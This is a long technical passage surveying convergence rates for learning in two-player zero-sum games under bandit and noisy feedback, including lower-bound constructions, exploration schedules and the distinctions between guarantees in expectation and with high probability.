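Noise removes much of this advantage. If each player sees the expected loss of every action plus a random error with mean zero and bounded variance, average strategies can still converge at a rate of T^(-1/2). But Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that the strategies the extragradient and optimistic methods produce may not converge, even in simple games.

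The known rates have improved quickly. Kenshi Abe and colleagues first proved T^(-1/10) and then T^(-1/7) in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024). In 2026 Zheng and colleagues reached T^(-1/4) when the number of rounds is fixed in advance and t^(-1/5) for a guarantee that holds at every round. Shinji Ito and colleagues obtained the same two rates in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Regularized Gradient Methods for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*.

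Zheng and colleagues add a small quadratic penalty of strength τ, which gives the game a single equilibrium that attracts the players. A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from:

1. The penalty shifts the equilibrium, which adds about τ to the gap.
2. With steps of size η, the players close a fraction ητ of their distance to the new equilibrium in each round. To get there within T rounds, they need ητ to be about 1/T.
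3. Noise keeps them about √(η/τ) away from it. With ητ = 1/T, this distance is 1/(τ√T).
4. The errors from the penalty and the noise are equal when τ = T^(-1/4), so the gap is also about T^(-1/4).

If the players do not know T, they must reduce τ as they play. The equilibrium they are approaching then moves by about 1/t per round, and their strategies lag it by about 1/(tητ). Balancing this lag against the other two errors gives τ = t^(-1/5) and η = t^(-3/5), for a gap of about t^(-1/5).

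An anytime guarantee does not require this slower rate. In *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, Kim and Alacaoglu (2026) proved a rate of t^(-1/4) for a method that takes one noisy gradient per round and pulls each player back towards its starting strategy. Their proof compares the players with the path they would have taken without noise, rather than following the moving equilibrium. That path has a gap of about t^(-1/4), and noise moves the players about t^(-1/4) away from it. The method's regret is of order T^(3/4), which Kim and Alacaoglu acknowledge is suboptimal.

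They also reach t^(-1/2) with two gradient samples per round, but the method must evaluate two different strategies under the same random noise. A computer solving a known optimisation problem can do this, but players in a repeated game cannot replay a round with a different strategy and the same noise.

These results do not carry over directly to bandit feedback. An importance-weighted estimate is also a noisy gradient, but its variance can grow without limit as the probability of an action goes to zero, so the assumption of bounded variance fails.

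### Reasons to want the strategies in play to converge

The most common argument is that players play their current strategies, not their averages. This matters if an opponent could find out a player's current strategy and exploit it, but it matters less to a player who cares only about its total loss. If a player's regret is R after T rounds, its average loss is at most the value of the game plus R/T, whatever the opponent does. A player's strategy can therefore cycle forever while the player still does about as well in the long run as if it had played an equilibrium strategy.

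A more practical argument for last-iterate convergence is that it can avoid the need to average neural networks. Fiegel and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that averaging is simple and takes little computation when a strategy is a table of probabilities, but that nobody has a clear way to average strategies represented by networks. Averaging the networks' weights does not generally average their behaviour. In a matrix game, a player could instead save its past networks and pick one at random before each round, which reproduces the average strategy exactly but requires storage. The argument also does not apply to every algorithm with last-iterate convergence, because the method by Cai and colleagues and one of the two algorithms by Fiegel and colleagues compute averages themselves.

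Cai, Farina and colleagues add that convergence rules out cycles and chaos, and that averaging cannot be used in some nonconvex optimisation problems. The first point helps anyone who wants to predict what the players will do. The second is weaker support for the results on matrix games, because their proofs rely on the payoff being linear in each player's strategy.

Under bandit feedback, convergence of the strategies in play also comes with a weaker regret guarantee. When both players use the algorithm, a gap of t^(-1/4) in every round t guarantees a total regret of about T^(3/4) after T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After a million rounds, that is roughly 32,000. An ordinary no-regret algorithm guarantees about √T, or 1,000, against any opponent.

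## Why unseen actions slow learning down

In some games, the closer one player gets to equilibrium, the less the other can learn from its own losses. In 2025 Fiegel and colleagues used this to prove that the strategies in play cannot converge as fast as their averages. Until then the best known lower bound was t^(-1/2), which comes from the one-player bandit problem. Cai and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether a stronger bound was possible.

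### A family of two-by-two games

The proof uses games in which every loss is 0 or 1. The table gives the probability that the loss is 1, where ε is a fixed number between −1/12 and 1/12 that the players do not know.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the max-player mixes the columns evenly, row 1 has an average loss of ½(2/3 − ε) + ½(1/3 + ε) = 1/2, and row 2's average loss is also 1/2. The unknown ε cancels, so an even split is the max-player's only equilibrium strategy in every game of the family, and the value is always 1/2.

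The min-player's equilibrium strategy does depend on ε, because it has to make the two columns equally good for the max-player. If the min-player uses row 1 with probability x, column 1 pays 1/3 + x(1/3 − ε) and column 2 pays 2/3 − x(1/3 − ε). These are equal when

x = 1/(2 − 6ε)

For ε = 0.05 this is 1/1.7, or about 0.588, and for ε = −0.05 it is 1/2.3, or about 0.435. A min-player who does not know the sign can play each row with probability 1/2, but the max-player's best response then gets 0.025 more than the value in either game. No other strategy does better in both games, because if x is at most 1/2, column 2 gives the max-player at least 0.525 when ε is 0.05, and if x is at least 1/2, column 1 gives at least 0.525 when ε is −0.05. The min-player therefore has to find out which game it is playing to guarantee a gap below 0.025.

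### What one round reveals

Suppose the max-player uses column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. The min-player then suffers a loss of 1 with probability

row 1: 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε

row 2: 1/2 − δ/3

The losses in row 2 don't depend on ε, and those in row 1 depend on it only through the product εδ. If the max-player is exactly at equilibrium, every loss is a fair coin toss in every game of the family, so the min-player could play forever without learning which game it is playing.

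The next table shows how hard it is to tell ε = 0.05 from ε = −0.05. The last column gives roughly how many times the min-player must play row 1 to decide with 99% confidence, even if it knows δ.

| Max-player's use of column 1 | Its contribution to the gap | Chance of a 1 in row 1, ε = 0.05 | Chance of a 1 in row 1, ε = −0.05 | Plays of row 1 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167 | 0.617 | 0.717 | 475 |
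| 75% | 0.083 | 0.558 | 0.608 | 2,100 |
| 55% | 0.017 | 0.512 | 0.522 | 54,000 |
| 50.5% | 0.0017 | 0.5012 | 0.5022 | 5,400,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No number is enough |

Halving δ roughly quadruples the number of plays. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the same scaling. For two coins that show 1 with probabilities p and q, the divergence is at most (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). The probabilities for row 1 differ by 2δε between the game with ε = 0 and the game with some other ε, and they always lie between 1/4 and 3/4. One play of row 1 therefore provides at most (64/3)δ²ε² of information, which Fiegel and colleagues round up to 24δ²ε².

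This difficulty arises because the losses contain almost no information about ε, so a better estimator would not help. Rare actions are not the cause. The min-player plays each row about half the time near equilibrium, so its importance-weighted estimates have modest variance.

### The L^p rate

How much this slows the players down depends on how one measures a gap that varies by chance. An algorithm has an L^p rate of f(t) if, at every round t,

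(E[gap(xₜ, yₜ)^p])^(1/p) ≤ f(t)

For p = 1, this bounds the expected gap. Larger values of p give more weight to rare, large gaps. If the gap is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, its L¹ size is 0.001, its L² size is about 0.032 and its L⁴ size is about 0.18.

The max-player can provide information by deviating a little in every round, or by deviating a lot in a few random rounds and playing evenly in the rest. Suppose the L^p size of the gap may be at most g in a given round. Constant small deviations of about g provide information of order g²ε². Using a single column with probability g^p, and playing evenly otherwise, also keeps the L^p size near g but provides g^p ε² on average. Since g is less than 1, the rare large deviations provide more information than the small ones when p is below 2, about as much when p = 2, and less when p is above 2.

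The exponent follows from a short calculation for p up to 2. Suppose the L^p gap falls as t^(-α).

1. The max-player can provide information of about t^(-αp) ε² in round t, which adds up to about T^(1−αp) ε² over T rounds.
2. To tell ε from −ε, the min-player needs this total to be around 1. It therefore cannot detect an ε smaller than about T^(-(1−αp)/2).
3. An undetected ε leaves a gap of about the same size, so α can be at most (1 − αp)/2.
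4. Solving for α gives α = 1/(2 + p).

The limit is therefore t^(-1/3) for p = 1 and t^(-1/4) for p = 2. For p > 2 it stays at t^(-1/4), because the L^p norm of a gap is never smaller than its L² norm. As p approaches zero, the limit approaches t^(-1/2), because rare bad rounds contribute very little.

Papers that cite this result give different exponents because they refer to different values of p. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives t^(-1/3), while *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives t^(-1/4) for L² convergence. The exponent 1/4 also matters for high-probability guarantees.

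### The proof and its constants

For any p between 0 and 2, Fiegel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an L^p rate of

(4^(-1/p)/118) · t^(-1/(2+p))

for all games in the family if nobody observes the columns the max-player draws. This remains true if the guarantee only has to hold from some fixed round onwards. The constant is 1/472 for p = 1 and 1/236 for p = 2. The proof supposes that an algorithm has an L^p rate of at most t^(-1/(2+p)), and compares what happens when ε is zero with what happens when it is slightly positive or negative.

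1. When ε is zero, a max-player who deviates by δ creates a gap of at least |δ|/3. The guarantee on the gap therefore limits how far the max-player can deviate.
2. The players' record up to round T consists of any random seed, the min-player's actions and the losses. The divergence between the distributions of this record in two games is the sum of the expected divergences at each draw. The seed and the min-player's choices add nothing, because they follow the same rule in both games. The losses add at most 24ε² times the expected sum of δ².
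3. Since |δ| is below 1 and p is at most 2, δ² ≤ |δ|^p ≤ (3 · gap)^p ≤ 9 · gap^p. The total is therefore at most 216ε² times the sum of E[gap^p].
4. The guarantee bounds E[gap^p] by t^(-p/(2+p)), and these terms add up to at most 2T^(2/(2+p)). The divergence is thus at most 432ε² T^(2/(2+p)), plus a fixed amount for any early rounds the guarantee does not cover.
5. Pinsker's inequality states that if two distributions have divergence D, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(D/2). Here that is 6√6 · ε T^(1/(2+p)). Choosing ε = T^(-1/(2+p))/(24√6) makes it 1/4.
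6. When ε is zero, the min-player in round T either puts at most half its weight on row 1 with probability at least 1/2, or puts at least half there with probability at least 1/2. Choose the sign of ε that makes this the wrong side. By step 5, the min-player is still on the wrong side with probability at least 1/4, and its gap is then at least ε/2.

The L^p size of the gap is therefore at least (1/4)^(1/p) · ε/2. Substituting the chosen ε gives the stated bound, since 48√6 is just under 118. The fixed amount in step 4 does not matter in the limit, so letting players explore freely for the first thousand or million rounds does not help them.

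With these constants, the bound for p = 2 exceeds t^(-1/2) only after about 3.1 billion rounds. Most of this delay comes from step 4, which uses 1 as the constant in the assumed guarantee, although the theorem only needs to rule out a guarantee with a constant of 1/236. Using 1/236 instead improves the bound to about t^(-1/4)/15.3, which exceeds t^(-1/2) after about 55,000 rounds.

The exponent cannot be improved for p up to 2. Fiegel and colleagues match it up to logarithmic factors with an algorithm that uses a shared seed. They conjectured that t^(-1/4) is also the best possible rate for larger finite p.

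### If the min-player sees the columns

The cancellation disappears if the min-player can see which column the max-player used, because it can then keep separate counts for the two columns. With ε = 0.05, row 1 produces a 1 with probability 0.617 against column 1 and 0.383 against column 2. With ε = −0.05, the probabilities are 0.717 and 0.283. About 475 plays of row 1 are enough to tell the games apart, even if the max-player mixes evenly throughout.

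Each play now provides information of order ε² rather than δ²ε². After T rounds the total is about Tε², so the smallest detectable ε is about T^(-1/2). The argument therefore does not imply a slower rate for the strategies in play than for average strategies. Algorithms that use the opponent's actions reach a rate of t^(-1/2) for the strategies in play in every matrix game.

In the proof, both players' strategies may depend on the whole record of seeds, losses and min-player actions. The bound would therefore still hold if the players discussed that record after every round, or if a single controller chose both strategies, as long as nobody saw the columns.

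A real max-player, however, sees its own columns, and in the signalling scheme described earlier it uses them to learn about ε. Step 2 does not allow for this, because it assumes the same record leads to the same δ in both games.

### If the losses are less noisy

The proof also depends on noise. Without it, the min-player could tell whether ε is 0.05 or −0.05 from a single play of row 1, because it would see a loss of 0.617 or 0.383 in the first case and 0.717 or 0.283 in the second.

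The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Suppose each loss is the matrix entry plus bell-shaped noise with a known standard deviation of 0.5, about as much as in a fair coin toss. Against an even split, the average loss in row 1 is still 1/2 for every ε. But the variance grows as the row's two entries move apart. It equals 0.25 + (1/6 − ε)², which is about 0.264 for ε = 0.05 and 0.297 for ε = −0.05. By a rough calculation, the min-player could tell these two cases apart after about 3,000 plays of row 1, even if the max-player keeps to the even split.

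Losses that are always 0 or 1 prevent this because their average determines their whole distribution. The theorem therefore still limits any algorithm that must work for every kind of noise, including the noise in 0-or-1 losses. An algorithm designed for one known kind of noise might do better.

Exact gradient feedback also avoids the problem unless δ is zero. If δ is 0.001, the expected loss of row 1 is 0.500233 for ε = 0.05 and 0.500433 for ε = −0.05. A min-player who sees these numbers exactly and knows the form of the matrix can tell the two cases apart in one round. This fits with the faster rates players can reach with exact gradients.

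### If the players see every action's loss, with noise

The theorem is stated for bandit feedback, where a player sees the loss of only one action per round, but its games suggest that learning would also be slow if the min-player received a noisy reading of the expected losses of both rows. The reading for row 2 would still contain no information about ε, and the reading for row 1 would depend on it only through 2δε. If the noise is bell-shaped with standard deviation s, each round provides 2δ²ε²/s² of information, which is again of order (δε)². The rest of the proof then works with different constants.

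This derivation again assumes that the max-player's strategy depends only on what the min-player sees. That is harder to defend here because, under noisy gradient feedback, the max-player receives readings for both columns, and these differ by ε on average when the min-player plays evenly. An algorithm that combined the two players' readings could detect ε after about 1/ε² rounds, so these games don't show that it must be slower than t^(-1/2).

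The lower bound therefore does not settle how fast methods for noisy gradients can converge. Kim and Alacaoglu reach a rate of t^(-1/4) with one noisy gradient per round, the same exponent as the L² limit under bandit feedback. This match suggests that t^(-1/4) may also be optimal for noisy gradients, but the argument above proves it only for the case where the max-player ignores its own readings.

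### Games with a strict pure equilibrium

All the games in the proof have mixed equilibria, and the argument does not work when each player has a single best action at equilibrium. An equilibrium is pure if neither player randomises, and strict if each player would do worse by switching alone to any other action. The following game has a pure, strict equilibrium at row 1 and column 1. The entries are again probabilities of a loss of 1.

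| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Once the max-player has settled on column 1, the min-player loses 0.2 more by playing row 2 than row 1. About 60 plays of each row are enough to rank them correctly with 99% confidence. The min-player can learn this while the max-player stays at equilibrium. In the earlier games, though, the rows become equally good as the max-player approaches equilibrium.

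The min-player's task is also simpler. In a game with a mixed equilibrium it must estimate a probability ever more precisely, but here it only has to identify the better row. It can then play the other row less and less often, as in an ordinary bandit problem.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that when a game's only equilibrium is pure, the strategies in play approach it at a rate of t^(-1/2) in expectation, up to logarithmic factors. Both players run Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm that Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin published in 2021. The players need no shared seed and do not see each other's actions.

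In each round, Tsallis-INF chooses the strategy x that minimises

(total estimated loss of x) − (2/ηₜ) · (sum over a of √x(a)), with ηₜ = 1/(2√t)

The square roots have infinite slope at zero, so every action keeps some probability. If an action is worse by Δ per round, its probability after t rounds is roughly 4/(Δ²t). For row 2 in the example, that is about 1% after 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights would reduce the probability much faster, which would leave the player fewer chances to correct a mistake.

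To prove the rate, let Δ(a) be the extra loss from playing a wrong row a against the equilibrium column, and define Δ′(b) likewise for the max-player's wrong columns b.

1. Compared with always playing the equilibrium actions, the players' combined regret is exactly the expected total of Δ(a)xₜ(a) and Δ′(b)yₜ(b) over all rounds and wrong actions.
2. The algorithm's own guarantee bounds the same regret by a constant C times the expected total of √(xₜ(a)/t) and √(yₜ(b)/t).
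3. Each term C√(x/t) is at most half of Δx plus C²/(2Δt). The first parts add up to half the regret. The second parts add up to order (ω + ω′) log T, where ω is the sum of 1/Δ(a) and ω′ the sum of 1/Δ′(b). The regret is therefore also of order (ω + ω′) log T.
4. The guarantee has another term that step 2 left out. It subtracts about √T times the divergence between the equilibrium and the players' next strategies. Since the regret in step 1 cannot be negative, this divergence must be at most about (ω + ω′) log T/√T.

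The divergence is at least the sum of the square roots of the probabilities of wrong actions, so the bound applies to the expected square root of the gap. In the terms used above, it is an L^(1/2) rate of about 1/t. It implies an L¹ rate of t^(-1/2), but Ito and colleagues point out that it does not imply an L¹ rate of 1/t, because a few unlucky runs could still have large gaps.

### The price in constants

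This result does not contradict the lower bound, because the games behind the lower bound have no pure equilibria and because the constants in this result depend on the game. If each player has two actions and the wrong one is worse by 0.01, ω + ω′ is 200. Ignoring logarithms and other constants, the result's bound then falls below 0.1 after four million rounds. If the difference is 0.0001, it takes 40 billion. Hait and colleagues note that these constants can be arbitrarily large, so the result gives no single rate for all games with pure equilibria. The lower bound does not give one either, because it does not cover those games.

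The dependence on the game is unavoidable, at least for regret. Ito and colleagues constructed games in which any algorithm with reasonable regret in every game must have regret of order (ω + ω′) log T. This holds even if one controller chooses both players' actions. To be confident that an action is worse by Δ, the players have to try it about (log T)/Δ² times, and each try adds Δ to the regret.

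The players can also use the algorithm to identify the equilibrium. After a number of rounds proportional to (ω + ω′)/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest of the differences, each player's most-used action is part of the equilibrium, with probability at least 3/4 that both are. For m actions per player, this takes at most about √m times as many rounds as the best method that controls both players. Ito and colleagues tested this on a game with 256 actions per player, running 512 trials for each value of Δ_min. The number of rounds relative to the theoretical optimum was lowest when Δ_min was 1/20 of the other differences, close to the predicted 1/17.

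The same proof does not give convergence in games with mixed equilibria. If the players' equilibrium strategies use k and l actions, the regret bound gains a term of order √(T(k + l − 2)). This term is zero for a pure equilibrium and √(2T) for the games in the lower bound. Step 4 divides it by √T, which leaves a constant, so the bound does not guarantee that the strategies approach equilibrium.

The regret can still be small if a mixed equilibrium is almost pure. In one example from Ito and colleagues, one player uses its less common action with probability 3ε at equilibrium, and the other with probability ε. When ε is about T^(-1/3), the regret is of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, rather than √T. They found a similar growth rate in simulations. The smaller regret makes the average strategies converge faster, but it doesn't imply anything about the strategies in individual rounds.

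*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the regret results to a player facing an arbitrary opponent. It compares the player's total reward with what the player could have guaranteed by always playing one action. This standard is weak in matching pennies, where any fixed action can lose a coin every round but choosing heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average. In games without a pure equilibrium, Tsallis-INF therefore falls short of the standard by at most a fixed amount, however long the game lasts.

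In games with a strict pure equilibrium, the shortfall grows only as log T, but the constant multiplying log T now depends on the product of the two players' differences. If each player has two actions and both differences are 0.01, this constant is about 10,000, compared with 200 when both players use Tsallis-INF. Ito and colleagues proved that a player who sees only its own rewards cannot avoid this kind of dependence on the game. They also give an algorithm for players who see the opponent's actions, and its constant can be much smaller.

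## Guarantees in expectation and with high probability

The lower bound from the two-by-two games is t^(-1/3) for the expected gap (p = 1) and t^(-1/4) for p = 2 and above. Papers quote either rate.

Players learn most in rounds where they are far from equilibrium. A bound on the expected gap allows a few such rounds if they are rare, but a guarantee that covers every round at once allows none, so the exponents differ. The table gives the best exponents under bandit feedback, ignoring logarithmic factors.

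| What must be small | Best exponent |
|---|---|
| Gap in any single round, with a fixed probability below 1 | 1/2 |
| Expected gap in each round (L¹) | 1/3 |
| Mean of the gaps in all rounds so far | 1/3 |
| Root mean square gap in each round (L²) | 1/4 |
| Gap in all rounds at once, with a fixed high probability | 1/4 |

The published lower bound covers the two L^p rows. The arguments below derive the other limits from the same family of games. Like the original proof, they assume that no player's strategy depends on the columns the max-player drew.

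### Simultaneous Explore or Exploit

Fiegel and colleagues match the lower bound for every p up to 2 with an algorithm they call Simultaneous Explore or Exploit. In round t, with probability

qₜ = t^(-p/(2+p))

both players explore, which means that each plays one round of EXP3-IX and updates it. Otherwise both exploit. Each plays the average of the strategies its own EXP3-IX has used so far, and ignores the loss it receives. EXP3-IX keeps its own clock, which advances only in exploration rounds, so it behaves just as it would if the other rounds did not exist.

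The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Suppose the players explore with probability t^(-a) and losses lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most 1.

1. Exploration rounds may have a gap as large as 1. They contribute at most t^(-a) to the expected p-th power of the gap, and so t^(-a/p) to its L^p size.
2. By round t the players have explored about t^(1−a)/(1−a) times. The average strategies therefore have a gap of about t^(-(1−a)/2).
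3. The two errors are equal when a/p = (1 − a)/2, which gives a = p/(2 + p). Both are then about t^(-1/(2+p)).

The next table shows this after a million rounds for p = 1 and p = 2. It assumes a gap of 1 in exploration rounds and k^(-1/2) for the average of k rounds of EXP3-IX, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| After 1,000,000 rounds | Schedule for p = 1 | Schedule for p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploring in the current round | 0.01 | 0.001 |
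| Exploration rounds so far | about 15,000 | about 2,000 |
| Gap when exploiting | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| Expected gap | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Root mean square gap | 0.100 | 0.039 |

The schedule for p = 1 has the better average strategies because it explores more than seven times as often. But one round in a hundred may be very bad, and these rounds dominate when the gaps are squared, so its L² rate is only t^(-1/6).

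The proved constants are much larger. For two actions per player and p = 1, the theorem bounds the expected gap by 68 t^(-1/3) ln(16t²). This bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, for roughly the first 44 billion rounds. Fiegel and colleagues chose loose bounds to keep the proof short.

### What the seed does

The players must explore in the same rounds. If each decided independently, exploring in round t with probability t^(-1/3), they would explore together in only about 300 of the first million rounds. Each would also explore alone in about 14,700 rounds, against an opponent playing its average strategy, and could not tell these rounds from the ones in which both explored.

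The players can synchronise their exploration with a single random number u between 0 and 1, drawn before play and known to both. Each player keeps the running total sₜ = q₁ + … + qₜ and explores whenever sₜ + u reaches or passes a new whole number. Around round one million, the total for p = 1 grows by 0.01 per round, so it passes a whole number about once every 100 rounds, and u determines which of those rounds is used for exploration. Since u is uniform, the players explore in round t with exactly the required probability qₜ. The number of exploration rounds is always within one of sₜ, which independent coin tosses would not ensure.

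Once the players have drawn the seed u, they follow a fixed timetable that both know, so for any given seed their strategies need not converge. The rate t^(-1/3) holds only on average over the seed, for an observer who does not know it.

Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's exploitation steps "have no practical use" and serve only to satisfy the anytime guarantee. After a million rounds with p = 1, the players have discarded the losses from 985,000 of them. If they had explored in every round, their averages would have a gap of about 0.001 instead of 0.008. The players also have to compute an average strategy in almost every round.

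In the games used to prove the lower bound, though, the discarded losses contain little information, because the amount of information depends on the square of the max-player's deviation from an even split. If the max-player deviates by t^(-1/3) in exploitation rounds, these squares add up to about 300 over a million rounds, while in 15,000 exploration rounds they could add up to 3,750.

### Converting one guarantee into another

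By Markov's inequality, an L^p rate of f(t) means that, for any single round t, the gap is at most f(t)/δ^(1/p) with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01 after a million rounds, an L² rate of t^(-1/4) gives a bound of 0.32, while an L¹ rate of t^(-1/3) gives a bound of 1, which holds for any strategies.

To cover all rounds at once, one can split the permitted failure probability δ among them, for example by allowing δ/(2t²) in round t. These amounts add up to less than δ. If the single-round bound grows like log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, the split multiplies it by only a logarithmic factor. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm in round one million rises from 3 to 31. If the bound comes from an L² rate, it grows like 1/√δ, and the split multiplies it by a factor of order t, which makes the bound useless.

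In the other direction, suppose the gap in round t is at most B(t, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

expected gap ≤ B(t, δ) + δ

because the gap is at most 1 when the guarantee fails. If B is log(1/δ) · t^(-1/4), setting δ = t^(-1/4) shows that the expected gap is also of order t^(-1/4), up to a logarithm. This works only if one algorithm satisfies the bound for every δ. An algorithm that needs δ as an input may fail with probability δ however long it runs, so the second term never goes away.

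"In expectation" also has a weaker meaning in some papers. Maiti and colleagues use it for results in which only the expected strategies, averaged over many runs of the algorithm, approach equilibrium. For example, if each player in matching pennies tosses a coin once before the game and shows that face in every round, the expected strategies put equal probability on heads and tails and have a gap of zero. But the strategies actually played have a gap of 2 in every round of every run. Since the gap is convex, the gap of the expected strategies is at most the expected gap, but may be far smaller. All the rates in expectation given here refer to the expected gap.

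### A guarantee for one round at a time

Players can do much better than t^(-1/4) if they only need a small gap with probability 95% in any given round. They run Simultaneous Explore or Exploit but explore with constant probability q = 0.05. After t rounds they have explored about qt times, so their average strategies have a gap of order (qt)^(-1/2). They play these averages in any given round with probability 1 − q, so the guarantee holds with probability about 1 − q, minus the small probability that EXP3-IX's own guarantee fails.

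After a million rounds, the players have explored about 50,000 times and the averages have a gap of about 0.0045, compared with 0.032 for t^(-1/4). The exponent 1/2 is the best possible, because it is already the limit in the one-player bandit problem. But the expected gap may never fall below 0.05, and about 50,000 of the million rounds may have a gap close to 1.

The players can also let q decrease slowly. With q = t^(-0.1), the gap in round t is about t^(-0.45) with probability about 1 − t^(-0.1). This probability approaches 1 slowly, reaching about 75% after a million rounds and 94% after a trillion.

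These guarantees do not contradict the high-probability limit of t^(-1/4), because that limit applies to stronger guarantees, namely a bound that holds for all rounds at once or a single-round bound that grows only with log(1/δ). Exploring with probability q = δ gives a bound of (δt)^(-1/2), which grows like 1/√δ and so faster than log(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

The logarithmic case follows from the L² limit. Suppose that in each round t the gap is at most C log(1/δ) t^(-α) with probability at least 1 − δ, where the algorithm may be tuned to δ. In a game of T rounds with δ = 1/√T, failures of this bound add at most 1/√T to the mean squared gap in each round, and so at most √T over the game. If α were above 1/4, the rounds where the bound holds would add less than √T for large T. The max-player's expected squared deviations would then total at most about √T, so the min-player could not detect an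 ε smaller than about T^(-1/4). An undetected ε leaves a gap of the same order with constant probability, which contradicts the assumed bound when α is above 1/4.

### A guarantee for all rounds at once

Zhang defines a uniform guarantee in the usual way: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most B(t, δ) for every t ≥ 1. Fiegel and colleagues stated their 2025 lower bound only for L^p rates, and asked whether t^(-1/4) was also the right rate with high probability. Their argument extends to uniform guarantees if the game is stopped the first time the gap exceeds the bound.

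Let vₜ be the amount by which the max-player's probability of playing column 1 in round t differs from 1/2. Suppose that, for some α between 1/4 and 1/2, an algorithm has at least a 90% chance in every game of the family of keeping the gap below C t^(-α) in all rounds.

1. Take the game with ε = 0, where the gap is at least |vₜ|/3. With probability at least 90%, |vₜ| is at most 3C t^(-α) in every round. Stop the game just before the first round in which this fails, or before round T if that comes sooner.
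2. In the rounds that remain, the squared deviations are at most 9C² t^(-2α), and they add up to at most order T^(1−2α). The divergence between the records of this stopped game for ε = 0 and for some other ε is at most 24ε² times that sum.
3. Choose ε to be a small constant times T^(-(1/2−α)), so that the divergence is at most 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event in the stopped game then differs by at most 25 percentage points between ε = 0 and either ε or −ε.
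4. When ε = 0, the players reach round T without a violation with probability at least 90%. With probability at least 45%, they therefore reach it with the min-player on one particular side, either with at most half its weight on row 1 or with at least half. Choose the sign of ε that makes this the wrong side.
5. In that game, the players reach round T with the min-player on the wrong side with probability at least 20%. The gap is then at least ε/2. Since the algorithm may fail only 10% of the time, C t^(-α) must be at least ε/2 at t = T.
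6. But ε shrinks like T^(-(1/2−α)), which is slower than T^(-α) when α is above 1/4. For large T this is a contradiction.

Choosing a smaller constant in step 3 extends the proof to any failure probability below one in three. At α = 1/4, the same calculation shows that no algorithm can keep the gap below 0.09 t^(-1/4) in all rounds of every game in the family with 90% probability. This bound exceeds t^(-1/2) after about 15,000 rounds.

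The proof has to stop the game because a guarantee with 90% probability does not cover the other 10% of runs. In those runs, the max-player could play column 1 forever and give the min-player plenty of information. The runs' contribution to the expected squared deviations would then grow in proportion to T and outweigh the rest. Stopping at the first violation removes the later rounds of the failing runs but keeps the 90% of runs in which the guarantee holds.

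The same step shows why the argument does not apply to players who explore with constant probability. In this family of games, they may violate the bound after the first few dozen rounds, so hardly any of their runs would reach round T.

### The total gap over a game

The sum of the gaps over T rounds measures how far the players were from equilibrium over the whole game. Hait and colleagues note that it equals the players' combined dynamic regret, which compares each player with its best response in every round instead of with one fixed action. Under bandit feedback, players can keep ordinary regret to order √T but not the sum of the gaps, even if they know T in advance.

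For a lower bound, suppose the expected sum of the gaps is S when ε = 0. The gap is at least |vₜ|/3, and |vₜ| is at most 1/2, so the expected squared deviations add up to at most 1.5S. The record therefore provides at most 36ε²S of information about ε. As long as this is below 1/8, the min-player cannot reliably distinguish ε from −ε at any point in the game. In each round, its probabilities of being on the wrong side in the two games add up to at least 1/2, and the gap is at least ε/2 when it is on the wrong side. The gaps therefore total at least εT/8 in one of the two games.

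The players do best by balancing S against εT/8, which makes ε about T^(-1/3) and both sums about T^(2/3). With the constants included, the expected sum is at least 0.038 T^(2/3) in at least one game of the family. Over a million rounds, this lower bound is about 380.

The players can attain this order without a seed by following a fixed public timetable. They explore whenever the running total of t^(-1/3) reaches a new whole number, and otherwise play their averages. In a million rounds, the exploration rounds contribute at most about 15,000 to the sum and the other rounds about 12,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Knowing in advance when the exploration rounds will come does not change the sum. The mean gap per round is of order T^(-1/3), which is therefore the best random-iterate rate, although the strategies in play still do not converge.

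If the players know T, they can instead explore for the first T^(2/3) rounds and then play the resulting averages for the rest of the game. In a million-round game, they explore for 10,000 rounds and then play 990,000 rounds with a gap of about 0.01, so the gaps over the whole game add up to about 20,000. With high probability, the gap is small in all the later rounds simultaneously. This does not contradict the limit for uniform guarantees, because the exploration phase grows with T, and an anytime algorithm cannot put all its exploration at the beginning.

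The total also shows how much hidden actions slow learning. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) studies a single learner who chooses both players' strategies and sees both actions. In each round, the learner draws a random payoff matrix that fits the observations so far and plays an equilibrium of that matrix. For any fixed game with one equilibrium, the expected sum of the gaps is of order √T, or log T if the equilibrium is pure. The paper's exact formula implies that in a two-by-two game whose only equilibrium has both players choosing each action half the time, the sum approaches 4.5σ√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, the sum is about 2,300 over a million rounds.

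### Whether the seed is necessary

No published algorithm appears to reach t^(-1/3) in expectation without a shared seed. The best known bound without one is t^(-1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2026 for an algorithm with a log-barrier penalty. Their bound holds for all rounds at once with high probability. That is the best exponent for a uniform guarantee, but the lower bound does not rule out a faster rate in expectation.

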